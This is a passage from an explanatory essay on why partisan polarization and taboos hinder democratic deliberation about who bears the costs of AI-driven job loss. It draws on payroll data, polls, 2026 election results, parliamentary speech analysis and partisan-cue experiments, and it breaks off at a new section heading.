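# Polarization and taboo as obstacles to democratic deliberation on AI transitions

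## What the AI transition asks democracies to decide

The AI transition is the period in which artificial intelligence changes which work people do, what that work pays and who owns the gains. Like earlier waves of mechanisation, it will probably make most countries richer on average and some of their people poorer. Economists use the term distributional effects for who gains and loses from a change, and by how much. Technical facts alone can't settle how a government should respond to them. In a democracy, voters and their representatives decide who bears the losses, either deliberately or by not acting.

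A debate about AI and jobs soon extends beyond technology policy to immigration, inequality and trade, subjects that many democracies either argue about bitterly or discuss oddly little. People who lose office jobs often look for work in trades where recent immigrants are also looking. The savings from automation go partly to shareholders, many of them already rich, and some of the remaining work may move abroad.

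### Jobs and AI in 2026

Job losses from AI have so far been small in aggregate and hard to measure. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for American employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used ADP's records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by exposure to AI, roughly how much of an occupation's work a language model could do or speed up. They found no economy-wide loss of jobs. Employment in their sample rose about 6 per cent after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth.

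Workers aged 22 to 25 fared worse. Their employment fell about 11 per cent in the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI and grew about 10 per cent in the other three fifths. Their employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace (0.89 divided by 1.10 is about 0.81). With data to July 2025, the gap was 15 per cent. Employers mostly hired fewer young workers rather than firing them.

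Brynjolfsson and colleagues present the 19 per cent as a description and do not call it an effect of AI. When they compare the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed, young workers' employment growth is 17.9 percentage points lower, with a standard error of 3.6, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. When they also adjust for interest rates, remote work and the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap shrinks to 8.0 points with a standard error of 5.7, which gives a plausible range from a shortfall of about 19 points to a gain of about 3. Which estimate is closer to the truth depends largely on how one treats education. The adjustment is right if graduates are having a few bad years for reasons unrelated to AI, but if AI is good at exactly what universities teach, adjusting for education removes part of its effect.

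Other data are less alarming. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses the US government's monthly household survey and finds no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026, even when it counts people who want a job but aren't searching for one. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) covers 41 countries and finds that the foreign affiliates of companies adopting AI end up with a smaller share of junior staff, mainly because the affiliates add senior staff. By contrast, *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports researchers' estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend implies. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic-era hiring may explain part of the gap.

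AI has probably begun to make some office jobs harder to get into, though nobody has a good estimate of how much, and American payrolls do not appear to show mass displacement. Governments may have to decide before the evidence gets much clearer. According to a commentary from Brookings, a Washington think tank, any lasting economic effect would likely take years to appear in the statistics.

### What a government can do

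There are roughly five responses, and most real proposals mix them.

A government can speed up AI adoption on the theory that a richer country can afford to look after more people. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists faster permits for energy and computing infrastructure among the ideas that their advocates would pursue almost regardless of how disruptive AI proves to be.

A democracy can restrict AI adoption by banning some uses, slowing others or giving workers a veto. *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America* (Garekar, 2026) reports that National Nurses United, an American union, insists that no technology affecting patient care be introduced without union approval. Anthropic has an interest in rapid adoption, but it accepted in *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) that retraining and job matching may fail if AI becomes a general substitute for human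 labour. Policymakers would then have to consider how fast AI is rolled out.

A democracy can train workers for other jobs, but how much this helps depends on who the workers are. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, estimate that 26.5 million of the 37.1 million Americans in work highly exposed to AI have jobs whose holders are, on average, well placed to change jobs if they must. Another 6.1 million are poorly placed.

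A democracy can compensate people who lose out, through income support, redistribution or shorter working time. The American think tank Third Way proposes wage insurance, in which the federal government would temporarily make up part of the difference when AI pushes an older worker into a lower-paid job. Brookings has collected ideas that include more generous unemployment insurance, taxes on companies' use of AI, and public wealth funds. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-time 50 per cent tax on AI companies' stock to start such a fund.

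A democracy can also leave AI's effects on work to the market, letting hiring and wages adjust. This is a policy too, though it rarely feels like one because it requires no formal decision.

Some proposals do not fit neatly into partisan camps. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, would put full employment ahead of cash payments. He would spend revenue from AI's productivity gains on new jobs in caregiving, education and public services.

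### The call centre

In a hypothetical region, 2,000 call centre workers earn 40,000 a year each, or 80 million in total. AI then does the same work for 20 million a year, and the workers find other jobs that pay 25,000. Owners and customers gain 60 million a year through higher profits and lower prices. The workers lose 15,000 a year each, or 30 million in total, so the region is 30 million a year better off overall.

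Economists tend to favour letting such changes happen because of that net gain. The winners could fully compensate every worker and still be 30 million ahead, but the workers are compensated only if someone taxes the gains and pays the money to them. The table follows the region for ten years, assuming for simplicity that the workers' pay never recovers.

| Ten-year total, in millions | Owners and customers | Workers | Region |
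|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it to the market | +600 | −300 | +300 |
| Full compensation | +300 | 0 | +300 |
| Half compensation | +450 | −150 | +300 |
| Two-year delay, no compensation | +480 | −240 | +240 |

Full compensation costs the winners 30 million a year, half of what they gain, and brings each worker back to 40,000. Half compensation costs them 15 million a year and leaves each worker on 32,500, still 7,500 short. Wage insurance that covered half the pay gap would have the same result while it lasted.

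A two-year delay costs owners and customers 120 million and saves the workers 60 million, or 30,000 each, so the region loses 60 million overall. When the delay ends, the workers' losses begin in full. On these figures nobody should choose delay, since paying the workers 60 million would help them as much at half the cost.

There are still reasons to want it. Compensation depends on future governments continuing to pay, and workers have grounds for doubting such promises, whereas a delay arrives at once. Taxes also leak: if collection and avoidance eat a fifth of the money, the government must raise 37.5 million to deliver 30. And time can be worth something. Suppose two years' notice let the workers train for jobs at 35,000. Their yearly loss would fall from 30 million to 10 million, and the extra 20 million a year would repay the cost of the delay in three years. (This only works if they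 couldn't have trained just as well after the call centres closed.)

Every option in the table imposes a real loss on someone, so the choice is a hard tradeoff. People who call one of these options painless have usually overlooked someone's loss.

Real call centres are moving the same way as the invented region, but more slowly and so far only in part. Global headcount is 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, an October 2026 analysis by the commercial workforce-data firm Revelio Labs. In middle-income countries, half of the call-centre workers who change jobs go into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay, and only 10.8 per cent reach the technical and customer-success jobs where pay rises. In a survey by the research firm Gartner, 21 per cent of 275 customer-service leaders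 had cut human agents because of AI, by 16.7 per cent on average (Gibson 2026, *AI’s effect on customer service headcount*).

### How immigration and inequality get in

Suppose the jobs paying 25,000 a year are in shops, warehouses and care homes, and 1,000 people arrive from abroad and apply for them. If pay in those jobs falls to 24,000, each of the 2,000 former call-centre workers loses 16,000 a year instead of 15,000, and their total annual loss rises from 30 million to 32 million. Software accounts for 30 million of that, but the competitors the workers see when they apply for jobs are the new arrivals.

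The wage might not fall at all, because newcomers spend money locally and staff firms that would otherwise shrink. The 2,000 are also new to that labour market, and they put pressure on the pay of the shop and care workers already in it. Still, the region now faces questions about immigration as well as AI. Should it admit fewer people while the call centres close, even though that would hurt would-be migrants and care homes? Do recent arrivals who lose call-centre jobs qualify for compensation? Even researchers have trouble separating the causes. Brookings lists reliance on immigrant workers among the differences between occupations that could be mistaken for an effect of AI.

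How the 60 million is divided affects inequality. Suppose 40 million goes to 20 owners who already receive 2 million a year each, and the other 20 million goes to a million customers through lower bills. Each owner's income doubles, each customer saves 20 a year, about the price of a lunch, and each displaced worker loses three-eighths of their pay.

The region gains overall when measured in money. But economists often assume that a given percentage change in income matters equally to everyone, which means adding up the logarithms of incomes. If the customers earn 40,000 each, the workers then lose about 940 units, while the customers gain 500 and the owners gain 14. By that measure the region is worse off unless the owners pay the compensation. Two people can therefore accept every figure in the example and still disagree about whether it describes progress. This is the old disagreement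 between left and right over redistribution, and it applies to any plan to tax the owners from the start.

### Two ways for a discussion to fail

Deliberation is discussion in which people give reasons, hear opposing ones and may change their minds before a decision. In bargaining, people trade offers and threats, while a vote counts opinions as they stand. The region could settle its problem either way, but deliberation adds the chance that an owner learns what a drop from 40,000 to 25,000 does to a household, or that a worker learns what the region loses from a delay, and that one of them then asks for something different.

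Two kinds of polarization get in the way of this. Issue polarization means that supporters of different parties hold opposed positions on a question. Affective polarization means dislike of the other party's supporters, whatever the issue. Affective polarization can occur without issue polarization. American partisans are known for strongly disliking each other, yet by Garekar's account, concern about AI still ran through both parties in 2026. Voters may agree on wage insurance and still want their representatives to defeat the other party's bill for it.

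A taboo is a norm that penalizes people for raising a subject or an option, whatever its merits. It damages deliberation in a different way from polarization. In a polarized region everybody talks, but listeners judge arguments by who is making them. Once one party adopts full compensation, supporters of the other turn against it, perhaps including call-centre workers who stood to receive 15,000 a year.

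A taboo prevents the argument from taking place. Suppose one councillor privately thinks the region should admit fewer foreign workers for two years, and another thinks that people who lose their jobs to a machine are owed nothing. Both keep quiet because of what their colleagues would call them, so nobody can tell from the public record how many people favour these options or whether they are any good.

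Remedies for polarization and taboo can also conflict. People who argue along group lines may need a neutral chair and rules of civility, but those rules can make a taboo option harder to raise. Blunt speech breaks a taboo but may deepen polarization. Some taboos also protect people, including immigrants, so breaking one is not always a gain.

One view is that the related issues are too divisive to debate. Any serious plan for the call centres has to say who pays and who may come to work, and citizens have already picked sides on those subjects or learned to keep silent about them. If that is right, the region will end up with the market outcome without anyone having won the argument for it.

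On the opposing view, the problem is the setting in which people argue. Citizens who trade insults online may reason quite well if someone selects them by lot, pays them, gives them all the same briefing and takes their conclusions seriously. Citizens' assemblies are meant to provide such a setting for ordinary residents. Expert commissions are meant to do something similar for specialists, as are negotiated settlements between employers and unions for organised interests.

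These views predict different things. If the neighbouring issues are too toxic, people in a well-run forum should still divide by party or avoid the subject, and any agreement they reach should collapse once politicians and the press get involved. If the setting matters more, participants should change their opinions for reasons they can state, and some of their recommendations should become law. The evidence could also be mixed, because a hundred people can reason well in a forum without changing the views of the millions outside it.

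## What voters and parties now say about AI and work

Pollsters in the United States now ask about AI every month or two. Democrats and Republicans give nearly identical answers to some questions about AI and jobs and differ by more than twenty points on others, sometimes within the same season.

### The polls side by side

In June 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned or more excited. *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reports that about half of each party felt more concerned and only about one in ten felt more excited. Republicans had been the more worried party since 2021, but in this survey the two parties were about equally concerned.

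Later polls covered different questions. The Greek Courier (2026), a blog, reported a poll from late February and early March 2026 on whether people saw AI positively or negatively. In May, Axios, an American news site that runs a yearly survey of corporate reputations with the Harris Poll, reported how many people expected AI to harm their own careers and wages. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) reported in July how risky people considered AI for society, and called the issue "relatively nonpartisan". YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a September poll on how serious the risks are. Later that month, the AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarises their answers.

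| Date | Source | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Pew's survey | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% |
| Feb–March 2026 | The Greek Courier | Negative view of AI | 56% | 33% |
| May 2026 | Axios | AI will harm my career opportunities and wages | 40% | 32% |
| July 2026 | University of Wisconsin–Madison | AI is at least somewhat risky for society | 85% | 84% |
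| 18–21 Sept 2026 | YouGov | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% |
| 24–28 Sept 2026 | Labow | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% |

The July row suggests that AI is not a party issue and the September rows suggest that it is, but the polls count different answers. The Wisconsin figure includes everyone who called AI somewhat, mostly or very risky, which is most of the country. YouGov's figure includes only those who chose the strongest answer. Suppose 85 of every 100 people in each party see some risk, but 50 of the Democrats and only 30 of the Republicans feel strongly about it. The Wisconsin question would show no gap and the YouGov question would show a 20-point gap, even if nobody had changed their mind.

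The wording of the polls varies too much for the table to show whether the gap grew between June 2025 and September 2026. The gap was one point in June 2025, 23 points in the poll of February and March 2026, one point again in July, and 24 points in September.

The question about pace is also partly about current policy. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story on the AP-NORC poll, notes that President Trump has resisted slowing AI development because he fears China would gain. More than half of Republicans said AI is moving too quickly, which puts them slightly at odds with a Republican president.

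### Companies, regulators and workers

Opinions of AI companies have clearly become more partisan. The evidence here is better because the Harris Poll has repeatedly asked the public the same question. In 2024 OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and by 2026 the gap was 12 points. Axios reports widening gaps for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok too. In the same survey, 44 per cent of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 35 per cent of Democrats.

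Anthropic is the exception, with a gap of one point, though it should have gained too if Republicans had simply warmed to AI firms. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Americans may therefore be judging each firm partly by its relations with the president. Signals from politicians or fellow partisans about which side one's party takes are called party cues, and they are one of the usual ways a new issue becomes partisan. This explanation is still a guess based on two companies, because the survey doesn't separate Anthropic's quarrel with the government from everything else people know about the company.

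Views of regulators appear to depend on who holds the White House. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that by February 2026 Democrats had overtaken Republicans in doubting the government's ability to regulate AI. Yet a 2026 Fox News poll found that 63 per cent of registered voters lacked faith in federal regulation of AI, a share that had barely changed since 2023. If both are right, overall distrust stayed about the same while Democrats replaced Republicans as the more doubtful party. CBS News reported that in May most Democrats and independents doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI, while Republicans were divided.

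People in both parties still want rules. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March. It found that 65 per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. Voters agree much less about who should regulate it. In December 2025 Fox News reported that 28 per cent of voters preferred the tech industry, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president.

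Voters in both parties can share a worry about AI and still disagree about whether to trust the companies and regulators. AI is not tied to a party, but trusting them means judging particular people, such as Sam Altman or Donald Trump, about whom partisans have strong views. A Democrat and a Republican may both expect the local call centre to close and want the government to act, yet disagree about whether this government can be relied on to do it.

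Work looks like common ground between the parties. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to protect American workers in its approach to AI, with similar shares in both parties. On other priorities, Republicans cared more about economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats cared more about environmental harm. Most Americans also suspect the industry's motives. When CBS News (2026) asked in May what AI companies were trying to encourage, 78 per cent said replacing human workers and 68 per cent said making tasks easier, so many respondents must have named both. According to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64 per cent of respondents to a May poll by The Economist and YouGov thought it unlikely that AI's economic gains would benefit everyone, and Democrats were the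 most sceptical.

But the pollsters asked about protecting workers as a goal, without mentioning any tradeoffs. In the region with the failing call centres, wage insurance, a two-year delay and a limit on foreign workers would all protect workers, but each would put the burden on someone else. The eight in ten could split along familiar lines if a question said who would bear that burden.

Neither party has won the public's trust on the issue. In April 2026 Fox News (2026) asked 1,001 registered voters which party would handle AI better, and 51 per cent chose the Democrats and 46 per cent the Republicans, a lead within the margin of error. When AP-NORC let people reject both parties, 39 per cent trusted neither, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more and 21 per cent the Republicans. In the same poll 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but very little of that disapproval had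 turned into confidence in the Democrats.

### The November 2026 midterms

Democrats won control of Congress in the 2026 midterm elections. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to AI data centres, the large buildings that house the computers, helped shape key races.

The election evidence on AI's salience, meaning how much attention voters and politicians give it, seems at first to conflict. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, found that AI came last among the issues driving people's votes, at one per cent. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and three in ten named the state of democracy. Yet CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026)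 reports from exit polls that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters.

These findings can be reconciled. Respondents who must pick a single top issue rarely pick a new one, but they may well say data centres mattered when asked about them directly. Some voters who put the economy first may also have been thinking of their electricity bills or jobs, both of which AI affects. Buchanan's own respondents also showed concern about AI, placing AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies when asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on.

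Local ballots gave a clearer result, with the side opposing development winning 40 of 41 contests over data centres, Mills reports. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or objected to construction and rejected 13 that would have helped it. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in these votes. The exit polls partly support his observation. Most people who opposed a data centre in their community voted for Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed one and still voted Republican.

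It would be a stretch to read these ballots as votes about jobs. People objected to electricity prices, water use and environmental damage, and some in Buchanan's focus groups called the buildings "soulless" places where nobody works. Voters may still have been expressing a wider worry through the only vote available to them, since a town can vote to keep out a data centre but not to stop a bank from replacing its junior staff with software. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard younger union members in Michigan worry about the careers they were just starting, and heard from voters elsewhere who felt the world was slipping out of their control. His account is an adviser's impression, but it is plausible.

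Some politicians shifted with public opinion. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, grew more sceptical of data centres as election day approached. Abbott lost and Shapiro won, so it is unclear whether the shift helped either of them.

The industry, meanwhile, tried to keep allies in both parties. Leading the Future, a network backed by Silicon Valley investors and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million in funding when it launched in August 2025, and its affiliates supported candidates of both parties. Much of this money flowed through super PACs, which may spend without limit on elections if they operate independently of the candidates. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), published before the vote, described AI super PACs changing tactics as they faced a backlash from both parties.

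Most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted the cryptocurrency and AI industries' spending together. Their side lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by 4 November, and they spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, puts the cryptocurrency industry's share of the $250 million at $170 million, which leaves about $80 million for AI. The losses do not prove that voters punished AI money, since 2026 was a bad year for Republicans whoever paid for their advertisements.

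### What members of parliament propose

Parliamentary debates show better than elections which remedies politicians are willing to discuss publicly. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches given between January 2023 and April 2026 in 33 national parliaments, including those of the United States, Germany, Japan, Kenya, Chile and India.

Chueri and Törnberg searched this collection with multilingual word lists and found 19,411 speeches that might concern AI. They then used a language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to pick out those that connected AI to work, which left 5,317. For each of these, the model recorded whether the speaker treated AI as a threat to workers, an opportunity or both, and up to two responses the speaker proposed. The researchers withheld the speaker's party from the model. Its labels for whether a speech was about AI and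 work matched the lead coder's in 97.8 per cent of 538 speeches labelled by hand. A second coder agreed with the model on 85.8 per cent of 190 speeches chosen to be difficult.

Speeches about AI and work are still rare, though in the combined figures they rose from about 0.2 per cent of all speeches in 2023 to almost 0.6 per cent in early 2026. Party families raise the subject about equally often but differ greatly in how they present it. About nine in ten radical-left speeches with a clear view present AI as a threat to work. Liberals, conservatives, Christian democrats and the radical right mention opportunity in 80 to 86 per cent of such speeches and threat in about a third. Greens lean towards threat, and social democrats mention the two about equally often.

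The responses they propose are lopsided.

| Response | Share of mentions | What it covers | Largest topic within it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | 55.2% | Support for firms, infrastructure, public AI strategy | Growth and national investment (39.1%) |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% | Worker voice, limits on surveillance, moratoria, robot taxes | Copyright and creative work (36.1%) |
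| Training | 20.6% | Reskilling, lifelong learning, AI literacy | Reskilling of employees (45.6%) |
| Compensation | 2.3% | Income support, redistribution, shorter hours, basic income | Income support and safety nets (64.0%) |

Enablement leads in every party family except the radical left, which mostly wants regulation, and the greens, who split evenly. Governing parties favour enablement more than opposition parties do. Training appears at similar rates nearly everywhere, while compensation is rarely mentioned, and almost only by the left. Job loss and insecure income make up 53.1 per cent of the threats that members of parliament describe, but they hardly ever propose to replace the lost income.

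Radical-right parties discuss AI much as the mainstream right does, emphasizing competitiveness and the danger of falling behind, even though earlier research linked exposure to automation with support for these parties. Chueri and Törnberg point out that such parties have reasons to talk about economic insecurity in terms of immigration and national decline instead.

Chueri and Törnberg suggest that compensation may be scarce because stable groups of AI losers have not yet formed. This fits the payroll evidence of small losses concentrated among people who never got hired, who are hard to organise. There may also be a simpler reason: politicians can promise investment and training without naming anyone who will end up worse off, but proposing compensation means admitting that someone will and raises the question of who pays.

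The 2.3 per cent figure depends partly on how the coders classified robot taxes, which are levies on firms that replace workers with machines. Chueri and Törnberg count them as regulation because they are meant to discourage replacement. That is fair for a tax designed to slow automation, but taxes also raise money, and the call-centre region would have to raise some to compensate anyone. Chueri and Törnberg later remark that the talk of compensation repeats conventional welfare measures and lacks AI-specific ideas such as robot taxes. That absence is at least partly an artefact of the coding, since their own rules count robot taxes as regulation.

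The topic breakdown allows a rough ceiling on how much compensation is undercounted if robot taxes are classed as regulation. Robot taxes would most naturally fall under safeguards against displacement, which make up 27.2 per cent of the regulation mentions, or about 6 per cent of all mentions. If all of those were robot taxes and were counted as compensation instead, compensation would rise to about 8 per cent, still far behind training. Copyright accounts for about another 8 per cent of all mentions, and some of that is presumably about paying writers and artists whose work AI companies have used, which is compensation in the everyday sense. The count also leaves out any speech that defends unemployment benefits without mentioning AI. The claim that politicians seldom offer money to people who lose out from AI still holds, but 2.3 per cent is best read as a low estimate.

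In this collection, members of the US Congress lean strongly towards describing AI as an opportunity, but most Americans don't. Chueri and Törnberg avoid calling this a failure of representation, because the surveys and speeches cover different people, countries and years.

### Who people expect to win and lose

The polls measure how worried people are more than what they think will happen. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, in *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians how AI would affect prices, product quality and jobs, and whether it would help workers or replace them. They used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people by the pattern of their answers instead of by age or party. People who expect lower prices, better products and useful tools for workers fall into a different group from people who expect the reverse.

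*New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Borwein and her co-authors that found four groups with different views of AI. Those who see AI as a threat to consumers and workers prefer policies that delay or prevent job losses, including bans on some systems. Optimists prefer policies that help people adapt, such as retraining. The groups line up with existing party preferences, and the researchers conclude that politicians could easily exploit the divisions.

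This sits awkwardly with Pew's tie between the parties, but the two can both be true. Half of each party may feel uneasy while having different stories about why, and it is the story that determines which policy appeals to them. On this view AI was already a partisan subject underneath when the headline question showed no gap. The study is a snapshot, however, and beliefs about a technology this new may not last. Magistro (2026), in *Mapping the Mindsets*, announces a two-year project to track them in the United States. (The same team has compared views of AI with views of globalization, in *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*.)

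People who see AI as a threat prefer delay, even though it cost the most in the call-centre example. That preference makes sense for anyone who doubts that a government will pay compensation, and politicians who hardly mention payments do little to ease that doubt.

A parallel survey, *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI*, put similar questions to 1,100 local politicians in Canada and 5,510 of their constituents. The politicians mostly thought AI would complement workers, and they favoured long-term responses. Constituents more often expected AI to replace workers and wanted protection against short-term harm. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for differences in the make-up of the two groups, so age and education don't fully explain it. Politicians in places heavily exposed to earlier automation were more sceptical of technology's benefits. That may mean visible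 losses change politicians' minds, though those places could differ in other ways.

### Do messages about AI move voters?

If many voters are worried about AI and politicians could exploit that worry, it is odd that so few have tried. To find out why, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues ran an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026).

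Only 24 per cent of Battiston and colleagues' respondents could say that language models work by prediction, and 66 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. The researchers then showed some respondents a short statement by a fictitious politician. In the optimistic version, the politician promised new jobs and support for AI. In the pessimistic version, the politician warned of fewer jobs and promised to protect workers. The balanced version combined the two, and a control group saw no statement. Afterwards, all respondents said whether politicians should intervene, which policies they liked, and whether they would sign a Change.org petition, which came in the same three versions.

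In the control group, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic message raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Support for redistribution rose slightly after all three messages, even the optimistic one, which suggests that the warnings about jobs did not cause the increase.

Willingness to act moved in the opposite direction. In the control group, 45 per cent said they would sign a petition. The optimistic message reduced this share by about 3 percentage points and the balanced message by 3.5. People also shifted towards the balanced petition and away from the other two. The messages mostly weakened people's prior beliefs, with optimistic messages making pessimists less pessimistic and warnings making optimists less optimistic.

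Battiston and colleagues use this to explain the parties' silence. Populists look for issues that split the public, but views on AI are mostly moderate. The traditional parties of left and right can't easily use their usual tools, because frightening voters about AI does not make them more supportive of redistribution. And no party knows which voters to appeal to, because nobody knows who the long-term winners and losers will be.

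The explanation has weaknesses unrelated to the date. According to the paper's subtitle, politicizing AI reduces mobilization, but the pessimistic message had no significant effect on willingness to sign. A party campaigning against AI would use that message, and on this evidence it would gain some support for intervention without measurably reducing willingness to sign. Stated willingness is also weak evidence of action, since only about 3 per cent of the sample went on to sign. In a follow-up with 2,991 of the respondents about two months later, the effect on policy views had disappeared. The politician was fictitious, so respondents had no real leader to follow or resist, whereas the parties' split over OpenAI seems to come from loyalty to real leaders.

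The 2026 evidence shows that the premise that parties leave AI alone no longer holds in the United States. Two senior governors shifted their positions on data centres during a campaign, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a federal moratorium on new ones. Voters mobilised readily once they had something concrete to vote against. American views also look less moderate now, with a 24-point gap between the parties on whether the risks are very serious. Battiston and colleagues found that messages increased polarization among people with jobs highly exposed to AI, a group that may matter more if job losses spread. Germany and Italy have no similar series of 2026 polls to compare with the experiment.

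Their point about uncertainty has held up better. The best American payroll data still do not show how many young workers have lost out because of AI, and a party that wants to compensate them would first have to identify them. Mamo also mentioned possible rules on AI-related layoffs, but conceded that it would be hard to establish when automation was the cause. Asked at a post-election discussion how policymakers could answer workers' fears, he replied, "I don't think we have a robust policy response set of answers yet."

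## How a new issue becomes a party issue

When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, American voters had no party line to follow on AI and jobs. Such lines usually form in stages, and the region with the failing call centres can illustrate them.

Suppose somebody proposes wage insurance. Hardly anyone has heard of it, so voters who are asked about it in a poll answer almost at random or go by what the name reminds them of. Then a few people with an audience, perhaps a mayor and a radio host, take positions. Journalists mention the mayor's party, which gives voters a cue they can use instead of studying the scheme. Supporters of that party assume they would favour wage insurance, and supporters of the other party assume they would oppose it.

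Cues can also overturn opinions people already hold. *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (Macy, Deri and colleagues, 2019) cites an example from the political scientist John Zaller. After President Nixon imposed wage and price controls in 1971, rank-and-file Republicans abruptly reversed their view of such controls.

Next, supporters sort themselves, meaning that opinion on the issue comes to line up with party. This can happen without any change in overall public support. Suppose the region has 1,000 voters, 500 in each party, and half of each party likes wage insurance. There are 500 supporters and no gap between the parties. After sorting, 80 per cent of one party and 20 per cent of the other like it. The gap is now 60 percentage points, but there are still 500 supporters.

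Finally, the position becomes a sign of party loyalty. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (Guber, 2017) describes climate change as an issue that started out "hard", because it seemed to demand technical expertise, and became "easy" for many people, who now react to it in familiar, symbolic ways. People who change their minds at this stage risk looking disloyal, so new evidence about the policy itself has much less effect.

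### Ten parallel worlds

This sequence leaves open which party takes which side. If the parties' values decided this, a party of the left would always support wage insurance. Macy and colleagues tested whether chance could decide it instead.

Researchers recruited 4,581 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, for two online experiments. In the first, 2,271 people agreed or disagreed with 20 statements on unfamiliar questions, including robot lawyers, licences for jurors and a ban on cryptocurrencies. They had pretested the statements to find ones on which people had few prior opinions. They assigned each participant at random to one of ten "worlds" of about 230 people.

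No participant knew that other worlds existed. In two of the worlds, participants answered without knowing what anyone else thought. In the other eight, they saw whether Democrats or Republicans in their own world had so far been more likely to agree, and the statement appeared in blue or red to match. Each answer updated this information for the next person.

Without the signal, the parties differed by an average of about 8 percentage points among people with a weak party identity and 10 among those with a strong one, and no single statement split the parties by more than chance would explain. With the signal, the average gaps were 21 and 29 points.

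The effect on each person was modest. Participants sided with their own party's earlier respondents 51 per cent of the time without the signal and 62 per cent with it. But the signal moves the two parties in opposite directions. If 62 per cent of Democrats and only 38 per cent of Republicans back a statement that looks Democratic, the gap between the parties is 24 points.

Macy and colleagues found that the parties swapped sides between worlds on 13 of the 20 statements. In one world, a Democratic majority endorsed a statement about students' character and Republicans opposed it, while in four others the positions were reversed. Across all pairs of worlds with the signal, the party more likely to agree changed 49 per cent of the time, about as often as expected by chance.

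Much of this came down to who answered first. The party gap among the first ten respondents to a statement correlated at 0.67 with the gap among everyone who followed, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring it gives 0.45, so ten people out of more than 200 accounted for a little under half the variation in the result. The parties' natural leanings, as measured in the worlds without the signal, predicted less. (Macy and colleagues give that correlation as 0.18 in one passage and 0.43 in another, and either is well below 0.67.)

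The statements also formed bundles, much as real opinions do. In two worlds, people who wanted to ban cryptocurrencies were less likely than others to think life would be better in 100 years, and in a third they were more likely to. Someone who saw only one of these worlds could easily have invented a philosophy to explain the connection.

In the second experiment, 2,310 participants competed for $100 by predicting which party would be more likely to agree with each statement. Before predicting, they had to pick the most plausible explanation for their party's leaning. Macy and colleagues expected the prize to strengthen the influence of earlier respondents, but that influence seems to have weakened: 38 per cent of predictions went against the signal. The first ten respondents now predicted the rest at only 0.42, while natural leanings did better, at 0.69. The researchers suspect that asking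 for an explanation drew people's attention to the statement itself. If so, that is mildly encouraging for deliberation, since a brief prompt to think about reasons weakened the cascade, although the worlds still diverged.

### What an online survey leaves out

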